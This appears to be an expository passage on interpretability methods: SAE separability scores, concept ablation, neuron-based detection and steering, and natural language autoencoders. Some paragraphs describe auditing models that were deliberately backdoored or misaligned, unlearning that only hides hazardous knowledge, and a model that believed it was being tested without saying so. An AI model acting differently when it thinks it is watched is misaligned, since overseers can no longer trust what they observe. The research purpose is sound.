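The Sparse Transformer tests whether dictionaries find known units, but not whether latents are less polysemantic than the units of an ordinary model. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using text with known labels. They tested Gemma 2 2B with SAEs that others had trained for it, and repeated the main tests on a DeepSeek-R1 model.

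Each "neuron" in this comparison is one coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. The residual stream in theory has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are an easier baseline for SAEs to beat than MLP neurons would be.

Their first measure was overlap. For each label, such as noun or verb, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation and counted how many were the same for every label. With four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own coordinates and 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents. An SAE with about 65,000 latents had less overlap on all five datasets.

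But this treats every shared unit alike. A unit that has an activation of about 5 on sports news and 50 on science news can still distinguish between them. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore introduced a separability score, which compares a unit's full range of activations on each of k concepts:

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on concept i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the k distributions are identical and 1 if no two of them overlap.

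For example, suppose a unit's activation is either high or low. If it is high on 90% of examples of one concept and 10% of examples of another, D is about 0.73. If the percentages are 60% and 40%, D is only 0.17. When the two concepts are equally common, D² is the share of the information needed to tell them apart that the unit provides, which is 53% in the first case and 3% in the second.

The team averaged the scores over all the units in a layer:

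| Dataset | Model's own coordinates | SAE, about 16,000 latents | SAE, about 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs did better on every dataset, and the larger SAE always did best. However, the score measures how well a unit distinguishes the chosen labels, not whether it has one meaning. A unit with activations of about 10 on world news, 20 on sports, 30 on business and 40 on science would score close to 1 while responding to all four. A latent that responds only to the word "Monday" might score close to 0, because Mondays come up in every kind of news.

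The scoring also favours units that rarely fire. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a latent that fired on only one example would get a perfect score. With four equally common topics, a latent unrelated to topic would also get a perfect score a quarter of the time if it fired on two examples, and one time in sixteen if it fired on three.

The stream's coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they don't benefit from this rule. The larger SAE probably benefits most. With 93 of its roughly 65,000 latents active at a time, its average latent fires about 0.14% of the time, compared with about 0.7% for the smaller SAE. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of each score comes from rare firing alone.

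#### Removing one concept without damaging others

The team's second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it tests the effects of changing the activations. The team tried to make the model fail on one concept, such as sports news, while still recognising the others. The simplest method sets the activations of the relevant units to zero. The team's own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each activation according to how typical it is of the target concept.

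Suppose a unit has an activation of 50, and this value makes sports 60% likely among the four news topics. APP removes 60% of the activation and leaves 20. If the value were equally typical of all four topics, the probability would be 25% and 37.5 would remain. APP does not change an activation that is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average on the target concept.

The researchers scored each change by taking the fall in accuracy on the target concept and subtracting the average fall on the others. On news topics, APP scored 0.347 with the model's own coordinates and 0.601 with one of the larger SAEs. It also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text when used with the SAE. The researchers tested four SAEs on five datasets and measured both accuracy and the model's confidence, which gives 40 comparisons with the model's own coordinates. The SAEs did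 better in 38 of them with APP and in all 40 with AURA, an earlier partial-suppression method.

The SAEs lost their advantage when the researchers used the crudest method, setting activations to zero. They did better in only 19 of the 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, the grade was 0.115 with the model's own coordinates and 0 with every SAE. So even the latents that respond strongly to a concept must carry information about others, or the model must be able to recover the concept from what is left.

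Separability also predicted how selective the changes were, with a correlation of 0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for setting activations to zero. But these correlations pool SAEs with the models' own coordinates. Since SAEs generally did better on both measures, the pooled data would show a correlation even if separability made no difference among SAEs.

The results clearly favour SAE latents over coordinates of the residual stream. They don't test whether ordinary MLP neurons are readable, which would require applying the same measures to activations recorded just after the nonlinearity.

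### Detecting and steering behaviour

People who monitor a model often care more about whether a method works than whether it finds the model's true units. They may want to detect harmful requests, for instance, or steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. For these tasks, dictionaries compete with methods that don't try to separate the model's features, such as linear probes and steering vectors computed from examples of the behaviour that someone wants to increase or reduce.

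Such supervised methods have often done better than dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues found this in probing experiments in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Wu and colleagues found the same with AxBench (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on criticisms of interpretability, links the AxBench result to a broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

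Supervised methods have an advantage because they learn from labels for the concept being tested. An SAE's training rewards sparse reconstruction, so the SAE may have no latent that matches the concept, and absorption can leave gaps in a latent that seems to match. Dictionaries can still suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do and these benchmarks don't measure.

#### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

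Ordinary neurons also need no labels, and they need no dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested whether these neurons could do the same jobs in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description, and the words that its write vector makes more likely.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionaries also fall short of trained classifiers on detection. Neurons did about as well as trained methods on steering. Steering with a neuron is simple because the network already adds the neuron's write vector to the residual stream. The researchers add more of that vector, whether or not the neuron would normally fire.

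Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAEs clearly beat what they called neurons, which were single coordinates of the residual stream. That choice of unit probably explains why their results differ from the ones above. An MLP neuron's write vector can affect thousands of coordinates, so changing one coordinate doesn't reproduce what any one MLP neuron does.

Neurons are also easier to compare between two versions of a model, because further training may change the weights but leaves each neuron in the same place with the same connections. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare every neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original. Features from two separately trained dictionaries are not automatically paired in this way, and a dictionary trained on the original model may describe the new version poorly.

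They applied this method to models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it sees a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. A third group had picked up traits through subliminal learning, from training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The finetuned models had mostly reused functions their neurons already had.

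Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, so the model answers badly on the relevant topics but still contains the facts. Testing only the model's answers would miss this, so the network's own parts can be useful even when a trained classifier is a better detector.

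#### A successful intervention may not reveal a unit

A direction that steers a model may not be one of the model's real units. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

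Hewitt's counterexamples show that a network can respond to vectors in much more complicated ways than it would if directions always worked like separate features. In that case, doubling a vector should produce more of the same effect, and adding two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the counterexamples don't show that typical SAE latents or neurons do. He also accepts that simple steering and linear probes often work well. But researchers who test a unit at only one strength can't rule out that it does something else at another.

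This matters for several experiments described earlier. For example, setting the Sparse Transformer's hunger neuron to −5 times its usual activation gave a result that fits the neuron's description, but the network never produces negative activations for that neuron. Milder changes at several strengths would give better evidence about what the neuron normally does.

#### Describing activations in words

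*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that describes activations in text instead of searching for units. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The method resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents.

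Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. In an automated benchmark, AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with the method did better than the baselines and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data.

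For auditing, this may be more useful than a list of latents or neurons, since the output is already in plain language. But its training, like an SAE's, rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their case studies with other methods. A description also doesn't identify which parts of the network did the computing, so it can't replace neurons or transcoders for tracing circuits.

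### Costs and guarantees

None of these studies tests every approach on one model. The Sparse Transformer comes closest to allowing such a test, but it is tiny. For larger models, the choice between methods depends on their drawbacks and on what their designs guarantee.

A dictionary reduces the model's performance only if its output replaces the real activations, though Bushnaq's estimates of that reduction are large. A redesigned network needs extra computation or makes worse predictions whenever it is used.

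Despite the word "monosemantic", no approach in the table guarantees that each unit has one meaning, so researchers still have to test that separately. An architecture can, however, ensure properties that people can check by counting, such as that only eight neurons fire or that most weights are zero.

| Approach | Works on an existing model? | Extra compute | Loss in capability | What the design guarantees about its units | Largest model tried |
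|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons | Yes | No extra training; some compute to describe the neurons | None | They are exact parts of the network | 35 billion parameters in Tigges and colleagues' tests; Cammarata reports success with models of up to trillions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Fitting each dictionary to up to billions of activations | None for observing; large if its output replaces the activations | Few are active at once | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters |
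| Transcoder | Yes | Fitting one for each layer, or one across all layers | None for observing; replacing every MLP layer changed half of the top predictions in one test | Few are active at once | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public |
| Softmax linear units | No | Little | Little, once a LayerNorm follows | None | 50 billion parameters |
| Sparse Transformer | No | About four times the multiplications in MLP layers for the same loss | None if the layers are eight times as wide | At most a fixed number fire, and the layer's output comes only from them | Five layers, with about 21 million MLP weights |
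| Weight-sparse training | No, though bridges can link a sparse model to an existing one | 100 to 1,000 times as much for similar ability | None if that compute is available | Each has few connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Modern layers in image classifiers | No | Retraining at the same size and on the same data | None reported | None | Image classifiers |
| Splitting mixed channels | Yes | Tracing connections, with no retraining | None | Together they reproduce the original channel exactly | ResNet-50 |
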